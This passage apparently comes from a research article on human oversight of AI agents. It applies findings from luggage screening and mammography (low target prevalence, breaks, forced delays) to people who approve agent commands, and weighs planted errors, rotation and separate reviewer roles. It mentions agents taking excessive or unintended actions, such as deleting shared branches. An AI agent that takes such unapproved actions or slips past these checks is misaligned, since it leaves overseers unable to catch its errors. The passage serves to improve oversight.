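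Five measures together explained 52% of the differences in score. The best predictor by far was performance on the same task when half the displays contained a target. The others were visual memory, sustained attention, the ability to shift attention quickly, and introversion. Better searchers didn't raise more false alarms, and those who did well with frequent targets raised fewer, so selection appears to find people who are better at telling whether a target is present.

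If scores follow a bell curve, choosing the top fifth of candidates on these measures would raise the average score from 40% to about 62%. The gain would probably be smaller in a new group, since the researchers fitted their formula to the same people whose scores it predicted. Students who scored higher also tended to take longer to decide that no target was there (a correlation of 0.79), so an employer would partly be selecting slower searchers.

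The tests took about an hour per candidate. The result suggests a simple trial for agent work, in which candidates review a set of commands, half of them bad. This would need far fewer commands than a test at realistic prevalence. But the students looked for letters, and skill at that may have little to do with understanding what a command will do. Selection also doesn't help a developer who approves their own agent's actions, since there is nobody else to choose.

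### Slower answers and different questions

Forcing people to wait before they answered didn't reduce misses in the 2007 luggage experiments, and neither did asking people to confirm their answers in other difficult visual searches. These results give little reason to expect that a compulsory three-second delay on an approval prompt would make checkers better at telling bad actions from good ones.

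Changing the question had a larger effect. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, even when no target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared. However, someone still has to decide whether the chosen item is a real target, and the effect returned when participants in a later experiment had to make that decision themselves.

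A checker could similarly pick the most worrying command in each batch of 20. For 10,000 actions, that would give 500 commands to investigate, at most 20 of them errors. Nearly every batch would produce a false alarm, but the team could send the chosen commands to a second person or an automated test without stopping the agent.

### Breaks, rotation and separate roles

Breaks had little measurable effect on the catch rate of either Buser's baggage screeners or the English mammogram readers. The mammogram readers did recall more women after a break, but this seems to reflect a lower threshold for recall, which also led to more false recalls. A ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work takes up a third of the checker's time. Breaks may still be worthwhile for checkers' comfort, or in work where detection falls steeply over time.

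*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends many measures for people who oversee agents, including enforced breaks. It also suggests rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with an agent and doing it without one; dividing long or high-stakes work among several people in shifts; and ensuring that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval. The paper bases these recommendations on earlier research and doesn't test them.

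Researchers have tried some of the other proposals, or something close to them, on people reviewing agents:

| Proposal | Result with people reviewing agents |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | Anthropic used one per tester to measure the catch rate, but didn't test whether planting raises it |
| A display that directs attention to what needs checking | No more wrong answers caught in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study |
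| Limits on what the agent may do without approval | People who wrote such rules in Yan's experiment stopped fewer excessive actions than those who approved each action |
| Training people to judge the agent's work critically | Dissanayake and colleagues' participants repaired more defects after seeing their results, but there was no comparison group |

None of these experiments compared rotation, shifts, breaks or separate roles with ordinary review. For rotation, Mitchell and colleagues cite a related 1996 experiment on how monitoring changes when tasks move between people and automation, but it long predates today's agents.

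Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation and separate roles keep working even when a person's judgement is failing, because they don't depend on that person noticing the problem. That is a good reason to test them, but they may also have drawbacks. A person who takes over halfway through a task has to find out what the agent has done so far and why. If they don't, rotation could make checkers worse at telling bad actions from good ones, even if it relieves boredom.

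Having someone other than the requester review an action has a similar drawback. A reviewer who doesn't benefit from quick approval should be more willing to query actions, which may correct a criterion for querying that is too high for the organisation. But a developer who asked for old branches to be deleted knows whether they meant the local or the shared ones, while an independent reviewer has to ask or guess. Separating the roles could therefore lower the catch rate for errors that depend on what the user wanted, even if it improves the reviewer's incentives. It also takes a second person's time.

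The same paper suggests watching for a fall in how often people disagree with the agent, as a sign that they are giving in to it. Disagreement would also fall if the agent improved, so a team would still need planted errors to tell the two apart. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to work to score well on the measure. Checkers who know that every missed planted error counts against them have a good reason to learn what planted errors look like.
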